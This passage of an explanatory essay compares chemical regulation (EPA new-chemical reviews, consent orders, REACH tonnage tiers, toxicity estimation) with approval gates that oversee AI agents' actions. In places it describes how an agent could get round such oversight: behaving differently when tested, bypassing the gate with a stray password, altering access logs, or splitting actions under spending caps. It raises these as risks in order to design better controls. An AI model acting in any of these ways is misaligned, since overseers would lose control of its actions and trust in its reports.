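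Chipmakers depend on the low-volume route. Bloomberg Government's *Semiconductor Makers Call EPA Chemicals Proposal ‘Catastrophic’* reported that when the EPA asked in an earlier rulemaking whether to withdraw such exemptions for PFAS, the Semiconductor Industry Association replied that doing so would leave companies unable to make devices in the United States. The final rule left the route open even for new chemicals that are persistent, toxic and build up in living things. The Ninth Circuit upheld that choice on August 26, 2026, according to *The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds EPA’s Process* (2026) by Keller and Heckman, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting the EPA. The court marked its decision as non-precedential (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* advises companies that a sealed process in a chip plant might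 qualify for such an exemption, but a use in household furniture probably would not.

### Two chemicals for making chips

Twelve days before that ruling, the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United, an alliance of unions, environmental advocates and community groups, had asked the same court to review the EPA's approval of two other chemicals. Common Dreams reports that the public knows these chemicals only by their notice numbers, P-26-0045 and P-26-0029, because the EPA treats their names as confidential business information.

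The Guardian reviewed the consent orders and reported that both chemicals are photoacid generators (Perkins, 2026). These compounds release acid when light strikes them, which helps print circuit patterns on a chip. They appear to be PFAS, but the EPA has blacked out too much of the documents for outsiders to be sure. According to the orders, the chemicals may present an unreasonable risk to workers and the public. An attorney for Earthjustice, which represents the groups, told the Guardian that the EPA admits it does not know what level of exposure would be acutely lethal.

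Under the main testing condition described in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026), the companies must stop manufacturing at set time limits unless they, or a consortium of firms that use photoacid generators, have given the EPA the results of certain tests. Until then, they may make and sell the chemicals within the other terms of the orders.

The plaintiffs say that testing should come before approval. Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals* lists cancer, neurological harm and sudden death among the dangers the EPA identified, and argues that the law does not let the agency approve chemicals for immediate use when it says it lacks the information to calculate those risks. The groups also suspect that the chemicals persist and accumulate in the body, in which case any released before the test results arrive would still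 be present afterwards.

In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would review chemicals for data centers first. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that a backlog inherited from the previous administration was holding up AI projects (Perkins 2025, *EPA Moves to Prioritize Review of New Chemicals for Data Centers*). The agency has also argued that chip plants use PFAS in a closed loop that limits releases. Critics reply that the plants discharge significant amounts into air and water, according to EHN's *EPA accelerates semiconductor PFAS approvals amid pollution concerns*.

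The industry's case is also mostly about exposure. Isaacs (2026), in *Testimony of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)*, told senators that chipmakers use photoacid generators in low volumes, inside enclosed and automated equipment. He was describing the whole class, not these two chemicals specifically. He added that plants can rarely substitute one chemical for another, and that approval generally takes longer and costs more in the United States than abroad. One supplier said that Taiwan had approved a new photoacid generator, itself a PFAS, in about three months for about $20,000. Another said that the standard consent orders negotiated by the consortium speed up the process, but that the EPA keeps asking for more tests with no realistic end date.

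Isaacs cites an industry guideline under which chemicals in workplace air must stay below 1 percent of the occupational exposure limit in normal operation and must not exceed 25 percent in the worst case during failures and maintenance. These margins are reassuring for a familiar solvent, but a new substance normally has no established occupational limit. If its lethal dose is also unknown, nobody can tell whether 1 percent of another chemical's limit would be safe for it.

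Still, the argument from exposure has force, because good containment can make up for a lot of ignorance about hazard. Suppose that making a chemical brings a benefit of 100 a month, and that if it turns out to be harmful, uncontrolled use does 100,000 of damage a month. Starting before the tests finish is then worthwhile only if the probability that the chemical is harmful is below 0.001. If controls keep exposure to 1 percent of the uncontrolled level, and damage falls in proportion, the threshold rises to 0.1. If the controls actually let through 10 percent, the threshold is only 0.01. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the estimate of containment is right.

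The form of the limit also matters, because a deadline in months restricts only how long the company can produce the chemical before the tests, while a cap in kilograms restricts only how much it can make. The cap is more useful for a harm that builds up in the environment. Neither limit helps much against sudden death, because one bad leak on the first day could be enough to kill someone, so workers must rely on the equipment and their protective gear.

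### How the review performs

According to Engler, the EPA usually received at least 600 premanufacture notices a year before 2016, but only 437 in fiscal year 2017 and 156 in fiscal year 2025. Companies must also tell the agency when they begin commercial production, which they did 364 times in 2015 and 42 times in 2025. Engler blames the review, and his clients say they have abandoned products or launched them abroad, but these figures alone don't show how much of the decline is due to regulation rather than other changes in the industry.

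His figures for decided notices, which come mainly from EPA data, show how rarely a company gets an unconditional yes.

| Calendar year | Notices decided | Decisions with restrictions | Notices withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 324 | 88% | 113 |
| 2019 | 293 | 81% | 43 |
| 2021 | 87 | 68% | 56 |
| 2023 | 101 | 90% | 32 |
| 2024 | 144 | 91% | 21 |
| 2025 | 89 | 89% | 27 |

Companies often withdraw a notice when they learn what restrictions the EPA is considering, so some cases that were in effect refusals are recorded as withdrawals. The agency made only 13 "not likely" findings in roughly the first half of 2026, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Beveridge & Diamond report that in all its other completed reviews, the agency found that the substance or new use may present an unreasonable risk.

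The EPA was still missing its deadlines in 2026, both the 90 days for full reviews and the 30 days for low-volume exemptions. Some cases take years, and one of Engler's client companies went into liquidation before the agency finished reviewing its chemical. On June 1, 2026, Beveridge & Diamond counted a backlog of 571 submissions of all types, down from 584 in January. At that rate the EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. In 2025 the EPA decided, or companies withdrew, a total of 116 premanufacture notices. That is fewer than the 156 that arrived in the fiscal year, even though companies now file about a quarter as many as they once did.

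Engler names several causes, including weak submissions, short staffing and the EPA's own errors, but he denies that missing data is the main one. Even notices with many toxicity studies sit in the queue. The agency's budget grew in 2023, and its decisions rose from 101 that year to 144 the next, then fell to 89. Engler also describes a client who submitted the same information twice and got two different answers. If that happens often, the outcome of a review depends partly on which assessor reads the file.

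### How sure is sure enough

Most of the dispute over these results concerns the phrase "not likely". By Engler's account, the EPA finds a risk "not likely" only if a chemical has low hazard for both health and the environment. Otherwise, it assumes somebody might someday use the chemical in a way that exceeds a level of concern, and imposes restrictions.

Engler's best example is a biodegradable laundry ingredient. The EPA's worst-case estimates did not show a risk, but the agency worried about harm to aquatic life. Using the EPA's own models, Engler's team calculated that processors would exceed the level of concern only if one known site mixed seven times the annual production into detergent, or one small facility packaged four times the annual production. Either amount was larger than the whole American laundry detergent market. The EPA replied that somebody could still exceed the level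 in the future, and restricted the ingredient.

The agency has a legal reason for its caution. EPA staff have told him that once a chemical is on the TSCA inventory, anybody can use it for anything, so a finding that considers only the first company's plans would leave later uses unexamined. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), an advocacy group, argued that the law requires the EPA to issue an order whenever a chemical may present an unreasonable risk under reasonably foreseen uses, or when the information is insufficient. It objected to an earlier policy of relying on significant new use rules instead of orders, which it said had led to a dramatic increase in approvals without conditions. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly argued that the EPA has to restrict a chemical if it cannot find that a risk is unlikely.

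The critics are right about the default, but how much evidence should overcome it is a separate question. "Not likely" can't sensibly mean that nobody can imagine an exception. The laundry case is a paid advocate's one-sided account, but if it is accurate, no realistic amount of evidence about exposure could have won the ingredient unconditional approval. This also weakens the incentive to produce evidence. Engler says that companies avoid the time and expense of testing because, unless tests show low hazard, they neither shorten the review nor prevent restrictions.

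A better rule would let the required certainty depend on what is at stake. By the earlier formula, acting is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below *B*/*H*, so a small *H* allows a fairly high probability. Eye irritation is a small, obvious harm that people quickly learn to avoid. Damage to a developing fetus is severe, and its cause may go unnoticed for years. Engler suggests something similar, reserving TSCA's powers for invisible hazards such as reproductive toxicity and leaving irritation and flammability to other laws. But nobody may know which group an untested chemical belongs to.

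Congress considered changing the wording in 2026. The House released a draft in January, and the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee released its own on February 26. The Senate draft would create a tiered review and define "unreasonable risk", but it left the deadlines blank (Borst, *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, warning that the changes would expose children to toxic chemicals (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

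By the end of June, nobody had formally introduced either draft. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from 2027. On November 12, Aidala and Hansen (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies, which had been due to expire on September 30, but would probably not make more substantive changes. In December, the drafts therefore had little chance of becoming law, and the 2016 wording seemed likely to remain.

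### More answers than yes and no

An action gate could give an agent the same range of answers that the EPA gives a company. Suppose the agent from the earlier example asks to delete the unrecorded storage volume. The gate could approve the request, refuse it, or send it back with a question, such as which program last wrote to the volume. It could also issue something like a consent order, which would let the agent detach the volume today but not delete it, and would require the agent to ask all staff about the data and confirm that a backup exists. The permission would lapse after seven days, and the agent would then have to reattach the volume unless it had filed the results.

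The lapse is the part most worth copying. Under the semiconductor orders, the companies have to stop if the results do not arrive. Drug regulators often approve a medicine on the promise of later studies, and the medicine stays on sale while they wait. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of 85 such commitments for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31 percent. If a permission ends automatically without the evidence, the company or the agent's operator has a reason to produce the evidence. However, the lapse must leave things in a safe state. Reattaching a disk does that, but stopping a half-finished database migration may not.

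The exemptions also have counterparts for agents. Work in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where mistakes cannot affect anything real, resembles laboratory research. Commands that can only read data are a little like polymers, because in both cases the structure rules out much of the harm. A spending cap is like the low-volume exemption, and a trial on a few accounts is like test marketing. But small permissions add up, as the exemptions for 600 PFAS did. If a gate lets through every payment under $10, an agent can spend $9,000 in a thousand payments of $9. The EPA's low-volume limit covers a whole year's production, and an agent's cap should similarly cover a running total.

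### When prior approval works

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. One reviewer can handle 240 actions in an eight-hour day, so with only one reviewer, rules or software would have to settle at least 95 percent of the cases.

Even then, the reviewer needs spare capacity. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision as 1/(*m* − *a*) working days, where *m* is the number the reviewer can handle in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. The average is 12 minutes with 200 requests a day, 48 minutes with 230, and a full working day with 239. Above 240, the queue grows without limit. A chemical may stay on the market for decades, so a delay of months can be tolerable,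 though Engler's clients have seen markets vanish in that time. For an agent that is supposed to fix a failing server, 48 minutes may be too long.

The EPA can manage with so few decisions because it reviews kinds of substances. One finding on a compound covers every batch the company will ever make, since all the batches are essentially the same. People could approve types of agent action, such as deleting temporary files that have a backup, in the same way. This works only to the extent that the actions within a type are alike. Like an allowlist entry, a type has to specify more than the command. An action that fits no approved type needs its own review, and novel actions are by definition the least likely to fit.

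Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval based on the results. One of their conditions for it is an identifiable unit. They asked whether governments could license the most advanced AI models as the FDA licenses drugs, and they found a poor fit in several places. For instance, anyone who deploys a model can modify it, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new product. A single action is easier to identify. It is also easier to observe, provided that the agent can reach its tools only through the gate. If the agent holds a password that works elsewhere, it can bypass the gate.

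The incentives in drug approval transfer less well to agents. A drug company wants approval for its next medicine, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust. It also runs more tests than it would choose to, because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. An agent has no such stake in its reputation unless its developers build one in. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in actual use. A drug company may be tempted to cheat, but the drug itself does not act differently because it is being tested.

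The hardest condition to meet is having a test that can measure the risk. Drug regulators know where to look for most problems, and they have decades of data on harms such as liver damage. There is no such record for much of the possible harm from AI, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. Prior approval therefore works best against a known kind of harm whose probability a test can estimate. A reviewer doesn't know which test to order for a harm that nobody has looked for, and has to rely on limits that work whatever the harm turns out to be, such as a small first quantity, a sealed process or a requirement that the action be reversible.

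## How much evidence is demanded, and when

A consent order can tie the first tests on a single chemical to the amount its maker has produced. REACH applies the same idea to most chemicals sold in Europe, with four tiers based on how much a company makes or imports in a year. The requirements accumulate, so a company in the top tier must also meet those of every tier below.

### Four tiers

| Tonnes a year | Annex | Main tests the tier adds |
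|---|---|---|
| 1 | VII | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; a single dose by mouth; harm to water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down readily |
| 10 | VIII | Mutations in mammalian cells; repeated doses for 28 days; a first screen for effects on reproduction; short-term harm to fish |
| 100 | IX | Repeated doses for 90 days; harm to the developing fetus; long-term harm to fish and water fleas; build-up in fish |
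| 1,000 | X | Harm to the fetus in a second species; a full study of fertility and offspring; long-term harm to soil life; in some cases, cancer |

From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a safety report that compares the hazards with the expected exposure.

Testing costs rise steeply from tier to tier. A mutation test in bacteria costs a few thousand euros, a 90-day study in rats roughly 100,000, and a full reproduction study several hundred thousand. GAO (2005) noted that some tests can take more than a year.

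The requirements are looser at both ends than the table suggests. In the lowest tier, new substances require the full set of data, but old ones require toxicity data only if they meet certain criteria for concern. Otherwise, according to reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*, makers need to supply only physical and chemical data. In the top two tiers, a company can register a substance without the results of the added tests. Under reachonline.eu's *Annex IX* and *Annex X*, it submits a proposal and a timetable, then waits for the authorities to decide which tests it should run. This avoids needless animal experiments, but it also lets a company sell thousands of tonnes a year while the fertility studies are still only planned.

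### Why tonnage

Tonnage stands in for exposure, which nobody can measure before a substance is in use. Companies know roughly how much they intend to make, inspectors can compare that figure with invoices, and people can't come into contact with more of a substance than exists. Even the lowest threshold, one tonne, is enough to give 2.7 million people a milligram a day for a year.

Scaling the tests to the tonnage also makes economic sense. Suppose that one untested substance in 100 is harmful, and that each tonne of a harmful one does €100,000 of damage. The average damage is then €1,000 a tonne. If a test would detect the harm and stopping sales costs little, a €5,000 test pays for itself at 5 tonnes and a €300,000 study at 300 tonnes. For unusually toxic substances, the expensive study would pay for itself at a much lower tonnage, but nobody knows which substances those are before testing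 them.

Tonnage can overstate or understate exposure. A plant may consume 5,000 tonnes of a chemical inside sealed pipes, while half a tonne of a fragrance ends up on the skin of thousands of people. REACH reduces the requirements for some chemicals kept under strict control within a process, but the fragrance falls below the first threshold. The tiers also count tonnes per manufacturer or importer, according to a table from the French research organization CNRS. Twenty companies could therefore sell nine tonnes each, 180 tonnes in total, without any of them having to meet more than the first tier's requirements.

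### Testing on request in the United States

TSCA requires no minimum data set for a new chemical. The EPA asks for the data that a company and its affiliates already have, plus a description of any other data they could reasonably find, and it decides case by case whether to require new tests.

Most notices therefore arrive with little data. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent included health or safety tests. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, gave similar figures before the 2016 amendments: 67 percent of notices had no test data, 85 percent had none on health, and more than 95 percent had none on toxicity to wildlife. Denison's *Testing analysis for TSCA new chemicals embraced by EPA’s Beck* (2018) reports that the vast majority still came without safety data after the amendments.

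The same post examines tests in the EPA's consent orders from 2017, using a list compiled by two animal welfare groups. Companies could keep selling indefinitely without doing nearly two-thirds of the tests, and needed those results only if they wanted looser restrictions. The rest were due when production passed a set volume or after a set time. Denison found tests due before sale for at least five of the 290 chemicals. The volume triggers resemble European tiers, except that the EPA sets them separately for each chemical and usually blacks them out in the public copy.

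Testing on request also depends on somebody suspecting harm. Denison's earlier post describes an EPA order for a carbon nanotube whose maker had submitted no test data. Because some nanotubes act like asbestos, the EPA said it could not determine the effects on human health, and it required a test. It had no environmental test data on the nanotube either, but it concluded that "no significant environmental effects are expected" and did not require an environmental test.

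A fixed list avoids this problem because the company has to run the tests even if nobody suspects harm. But the list covers only the effects somebody thought to include. CFCs would have done well on most of the toxicity tests in the European annexes, none of which measures damage to the ozone layer.

### A complete file and a sound one

Because REACH requires companies to file data rather than prove safety, a registration that reports tumors in rats can be as complete as one that reports no effects.

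The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks every registration for completeness, mainly by confirming that the file has an entry for each required test or a reason for leaving it out. The EPA also screens notices for required information before it starts its 90-day review, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Neither check shows whether the studies were done well, and a complete file may contain almost no data. Britain has had its own version of REACH, regulated by HSE, since leaving the EU. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* says most registrations filed by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules let companies supply it later.

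ECHA judges quality in a separate compliance check, which covers only some registrations. Between 2009 and 2024 it checked 15,500 registrations, or 23 percent of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). The share was 34 percent for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more. In 2024 the checks covered almost 2,000 registrations and 272 substances. In 2025 they covered nearly 1,200 registrations and 196 substances, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations*.

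These checks often find gaps. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) reports that ECHA made 183 of them in 2016 and sent 168 requests for missing information. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it together and share the data. In 2025, ECHA inspected 13 files from companies that had left such groups, and almost all of them broke the rules. Some of the gaps are in basic data. In one decision, ECHA asks for tests on aquatic plant growth and biodegradability, both of which companies must provide from the first tonne.

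The failure rate among all registrations is probably lower, because ECHA targets substances of potential concern and looks for missing studies on high-tonnage chemicals. But a company with a weak file has had roughly a one-in-four chance of being checked over 16 years, and it can usually keep selling while it does the missing tests.

Other sellers never register. Inspectors in 29 European countries made 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026). "No data, no market" therefore depends on border checks as well as on the law.

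### The abandoned revision

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to improve the quality of registrations. Its first draft failed an internal review in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). She said companies needed legal certainty.

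The Commission can still change the technical annexes through a committee procedure, without a new law. It could use this procedure to demand more data at low tonnages, but the plan to make companies register polymers appears to have been abandoned. In its June paper, the Council also suggests updating the data requirements to cover newly recognized classes of hazard. In November, ministers approved a law on chemical labels that postponed other revised rules until 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The law did not change the four tiers, so they looked likely to stay the same for some time.

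### What harmless trials prove

People often judge an action by its record instead of by tests, and assume it is safe if it has gone well every time so far. Statistics can measure how strongly such a record supports that assumption.

If each trial has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* trials in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05. If *p* were any larger, *n* harmless trials in a row would have been less than 5 percent likely. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* passes about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

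| Harmless trials | Upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (nothing ruled out) |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 |

The earlier figure of 3,000 trials comes from this. A first-ever action has no record from which to put a limit on the probability of harm. It may still be safe, and people may have other reasons to think so, such as experience with similar actions. Regulators likewise accept some predictions based on similar chemicals in place of tests.

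Building up the record can itself be dangerous. If *p* is 0.001, there is a 95 percent chance that 3,000 trials will cause harm at least once. A single harmful result would also raise the upper bound to about 0.0016.

Animal tests have the same limit. A standard 90-day study gives each dose to about 20 animals, and if none of them falls ill, the upper bound on the rate of illness is still 14 percent. An effect that strikes one animal in 1,000 would almost certainly go unnoticed. This is one reason toxicologists use high doses, which make effects more common.

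The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are similar and independent. Suppose an agent has deleted 3,000 old storage volumes, 100 on each of 30 servers, and that all the volumes on a server belonged to the same project, so if one was safe to delete, the other 99 were too. The agent then effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is about 0.1 instead of 0.001. The record is also weak evidence about a new server that is used differently.

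The rule also assumes that any harm has already come to light. If *q* is the probability that a harm shows up by the time somebody counts, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*nq*). Suppose people need each volume in use only once a year, on a random day. Thirty days after the deletions, *q* is 30/365, or about 0.08. Even if all 3,000 deletions were independent and nobody has complained, the bound is about 0.012, which is 12 times weaker than the 0.001 given by the original rule.

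Delayed harm can make the record worthless. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person inhales asbestos, so *q* stayed close to zero for years and the formula gave no useful limit, however many people had worked with the material. More trials don't help when *q* is zero, so somebody has to wait or find an earlier sign of the damage.

### Evidence that grows with reach

An agent can avoid some of this danger by gathering its first evidence where mistakes do little harm. Suppose the company with the full disk has 400 unrecorded volumes, and the agent proposes to delete them all. It could work through five steps, each affecting more of the real system than the last.

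| Step | What the agent does | What it may find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only inspection | Lists files, dates and the programs that last wrote them | Payroll records, or a program still writing data | The importance of encrypted or badly named files |
| Dry run | Runs the deletion script in a mode that only prints what it would delete | A mistake that adds the wrong volumes to the list | Whether anyone needs the right ones |
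| Test on a copy | Deletes the volumes from a copy of the system and runs the usual programs | Programs that crash without the data | People and outside systems that never use the copy |
| Small batch | Detaches 20 volumes from the real system and tells staff | Failures and complaints in actual use | Rare needs, and yearly ones |
| Full run | Detaches the rest, then deletes them after a waiting period | Problems too rare for the batch to show | Anything that appears after deletion |

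Inspection and a dry run take minutes. A test on a copy takes longer and needs spare storage, which this company lacks. As with the European tests, it makes sense to do the quick steps for almost every action and save the more demanding ones for actions with wide effects. Deleting a single temporary file may need only an inspection.

The small batch can catch common problems before they happen 400 times, but it can't rule out a rare disaster. If the agent detaches 20 volumes and nobody complains, the upper bound is 14 percent, as it was for the 20 rats, so about 50 of the remaining 380 volumes could still be in use. To guard against rare disasters, the company has to rely on backups and on a waiting period long enough for yearly tasks to come around.

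The European system also has weaknesses that a company should avoid copying. Its tiers count each manufacturer's tonnage separately, so a large total can get through with little testing. In the same way, twenty agents that each delete 20 volumes would complete the full run without any of them exceeding a small batch, so the count has to cover all the agents together. The top tiers also accept a plan for testing in place of results. That is tolerable if the manufacturer can stop production later, but a plan to test the backups next week does not help if the agent deletes the originals today.

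The evidence an agent should need depends on more than the number of storage volumes affected, since one volume may hold the whole payroll history while 399 others hold nothing of value. It also depends on whether the action can be reversed, so an agent might detach a volume after inspecting it but need a tested backup before deleting it.

### When the applicant supplies the evidence

Chemical companies usually produce or pay for the data on their own products. This puts the cost on those who expect to profit, but they also have a reason not to search thoroughly for harm. Regulators limit this problem by prescribing how laboratories run tests and keep records, and by checking some of the files. Under TSCA, companies must also tell the EPA if they learn of evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk.

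An agent that asks for permission is in a similar position, because it has a goal to complete and writes the case for its own action. That case can mislead even if the agent is honest. An agent that overlooked a yearly payroll run when it planned a deletion will probably overlook it again when it explains why the deletion is safe. A company might hire a second laboratory to catch a mistake, but an agent asked to reconsider may just repeat its mistake in different words.

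An agent's explanation for deleting a storage volume is useful evidence only to the extent that the agent would have written something different if the volume were in use. If one volume in 100 is in use, and the agent writes a convincing case for deleting 95 percent of unused volumes and 90 percent of those in use, reading a convincing case lowers the probability of harm only from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent. If the approval gate instead checks an independent access log, which shows no recent use for 95 percent of unused volumes and 5 percent of those in use, a log with no recent use lowers the probability to about 0.05 percent.

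The gate should therefore base its decision on things it can check for itself. If the agent reports that there is a backup, the gate should test this by restoring a few files and comparing them with the originals. A form with the backup box ticked can be complete, as a registration can, without showing that the backup works. Some gates go further and ignore the agent's reasoning altogether. This protects against persuasive mistakes, but it may also discard a useful fact, such as a message from the volume's owner, unless the gate can look up the message itself.

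Agents can also change the evidence while collecting it, which companies can seldom do. On many systems, opening a file updates its last-access date, so an agent that looks through an abandoned volume can make it appear active. If the agent has permission to edit the access log, it can also make a volume that is in use appear abandoned. The company should keep the log where the agent can't write to it, and give the agent a read-only view of the disk that leaves those dates unchanged.

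Spot checks after the fact suit actions whose harm can still be undone or limited. ECHA can find a gap years after registration and still demand the missing study before more of the substance reaches people. Auditing a quarter of an agent's detached volumes the next day could work similarly, because someone can reattach them. An audit of deleted volumes may only show what the company has lost, so the gate needs to verify the evidence for every irreversible deletion beforehand.

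## Estimating the harm of the untested from the tested

Regulators can't wait for a full set of tests on every substance, so they estimate many of the harms of untested substances from data on tested ones. They have four main methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-across | Test data on similar substances | A predicted result for a missing test | The substances differ in the one respect that matters |
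| Structure-activity model | A molecular structure | A predicted property or level of concern | The molecule is unlike those used to build the model |
| Uncertainty factors | A dose that did no harm in an animal test | A daily dose that is probably safe for people | The factors can matter more than the test |
| Threshold of toxicological concern | A structure and an estimate of exposure | A tiny daily dose that is probably harmless | The substance is much more potent than others in its class |

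### Similar molecules

In read-across, an assessor finds tested substances that resemble the untested one and predicts that it will have the same effects. The prediction can be wrong even when the structures are similar, because the body may process similar molecules differently. For example, the body turns the solvent hexane, which has a chain of six carbon atoms, into a compound that damages nerves, and workers who breathed hexane for months have lost feeling in their hands and feet. An assessor who had data only on pentane and heptane, which have chains of five and seven carbon atoms, would expect hexane to do little harm to nerves.

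Read-across is therefore more reliable when scientists know how a chemical causes the harm. *The TOXIN knowledge graph* describes a Japanese system that sorts chemicals into 33 categories, based on animal studies of 500 substances. Categories with a known mechanism and a clear structural boundary rank highest, followed by those with a known mechanism but an unclear boundary, and last by those with only a statistical tendency.

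Structure-activity models turn such comparisons into rules or equations. Some flag molecules containing fragments that are known to react with DNA. Others use a formula such as log(1/*C*) = *a* log *P* + *b*, with *a* and *b* chosen to fit past tests. *C* is the concentration that kills half the fish in a tank, and *P* measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. If *a* is 0.9, the formula predicts that a chemical with ten times the *P* is about eight times as toxic. This works well for chemicals that harm fish simply by building up in cell membranes, but it can badly underestimate the toxicity of one that attacks a particular protein.

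### Predictions against tests

In the early 1990s, Europe required basic tests on new chemicals, while the United States relied mostly on predictions. In a joint project with the European Community, the EPA (1993) compared its specialists' predictions, which they made from each chemical's structure, with the European test results. The project covered 144 chemicals, although some comparisons covered fewer.

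| Property | Agreement between prediction and test |
|---|---|
| Mutations | 94% |
| Breakdown in the environment | 93% |
| Short-term effects on health, such as irritation | 78–88% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82% |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | 71% |
| Solubility in water | 68% |
| Tendency to evaporate | 63% |
| Preference for oil over water | About 60% |
| Harm from repeated doses | 57% |

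Predictions of the physical properties and of toxicity to fish and water fleas were counted as agreeing if they were within a factor of ten. The physical properties were among the hardest to predict but among the cheapest to measure, so there is little reason to predict them instead.

The 94 percent agreement on mutations is somewhat generous because it counts 12 disagreements as agreements. Predictions and tests initially disagreed on 21 of the 144 chemicals, which is 85 percent agreement. In 12 of these cases, the specialists had predicted mutations and the tests found none, but the EPA thought the tests might have missed them. In six of the other nine, the specialists had no data, or no positive results, for similar chemicals, so they did not predict the mutations that the tests found.

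The errors on repeated doses were more worrying. The specialists underestimated the harm of 41 chemicals out of 138, about twice as many as they overestimated. Most of those 41 ratings were off by only one step on a five-step scale. But they rated about 14 chemicals, or one in ten, a low concern when the tests supported a rating of moderate or worse.

The specialists suspected 66 chemicals of causing effects that the basic European tests didn't cover, such as cancer or harm to a developing fetus. Predictions can therefore help people decide which tests to run, even when they are too unreliable to replace testing.

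European officials doubted that they could copy the American method, because it depended on a group of experts who had worked together for years in one agency, while Europe had 12 national authorities. They would use predictions to classify hazards only if the predictions were objective and precise, or if companies agreed that a prediction could put a substance in a danger category but never keep it out. This asymmetry makes sense because a company can correct a false alarm by running a test, but nobody has much reason to test a chemical that a prediction has wrongly cleared.

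Methods have improved since then, and regulators are still approving more. In June 2026 the EPA expanded its approved list with 13 methods that need no new animal tests, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

### Dividing by what nobody knows

Even a good animal test does not directly give a safe dose for people, so toxicologists take a dose that did no harm to the animals and divide it by uncertainty factors. *Utilizing Uncertainty Factors in Minimal Risk Levels Derivation* (Pohl and Abadin, 1995) describes the defaults at one US health agency. The agency divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If even the lowest dose tested did harm, the agency starts from that dose and divides by 10 again.

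The EPA's calculation for GenX is a good example. GenX is the trade name of a process for making fluoropolymers, the materials in nonstick coatings, and people also use it for the two main PFAS in that process. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) starts from a study in which mice had no liver damage at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Statistical modeling and an adjustment for body size turned this into a human dose of 0.01 milligrams. The EPA then applied four factors:

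- 10 for differences between people
- 3 for differences between mice and people that the adjustment for size had not covered
- 10 for missing studies, including some on the immune system and on development
- 10 for using a fairly short study to set a lifetime limit

Together these factors multiply to 3,000, and dividing 0.01 by 3,000 gives a safe dose of about 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram a day. North Carolina had started from the same dose in mice but divided it by only 1,000, without adjusting for body size or missing studies. Its safe dose was 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 30 times higher.

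In 2013, treated water from one plant on North Carolina's Cape Fear River contained an average of 0.631 micrograms of GenX per liter. A 70-kilogram adult who drank two liters of it a day would take in about six times the EPA's safe dose of GenX, but less than a fifth of North Carolina's.

Arnold & Porter (2022), lawyers for the manufacturer Chemours, argued that the EPA had significantly overstated the risk. Multiplying several cautious factors does tend to give a very cautious result, because few chemicals need every factor at its full size. But the factor for missing studies also gives companies an incentive to test, which Engler says the review of new chemicals often lacks. If a company supplies those studies and they find nothing worse, the safe dose can rise tenfold.

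### Doses that are probably too small to matter

The threshold of toxicological concern is for substances with little or no toxicity data of their own. It gives a daily dose below which harm is unlikely, based on the structure of the molecule. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, give these values for the European Food Safety Authority:

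| Type of substance | Threshold, micrograms per person per day |
|---|---|
| Class I: simple structure that the body processes easily | 1,800 |
| Class II: in between | 540 |
| Class III: structure that may suggest toxicity, or gives no reason to presume safety | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides | 18 |
| Suspected of damaging DNA | 0.15 |

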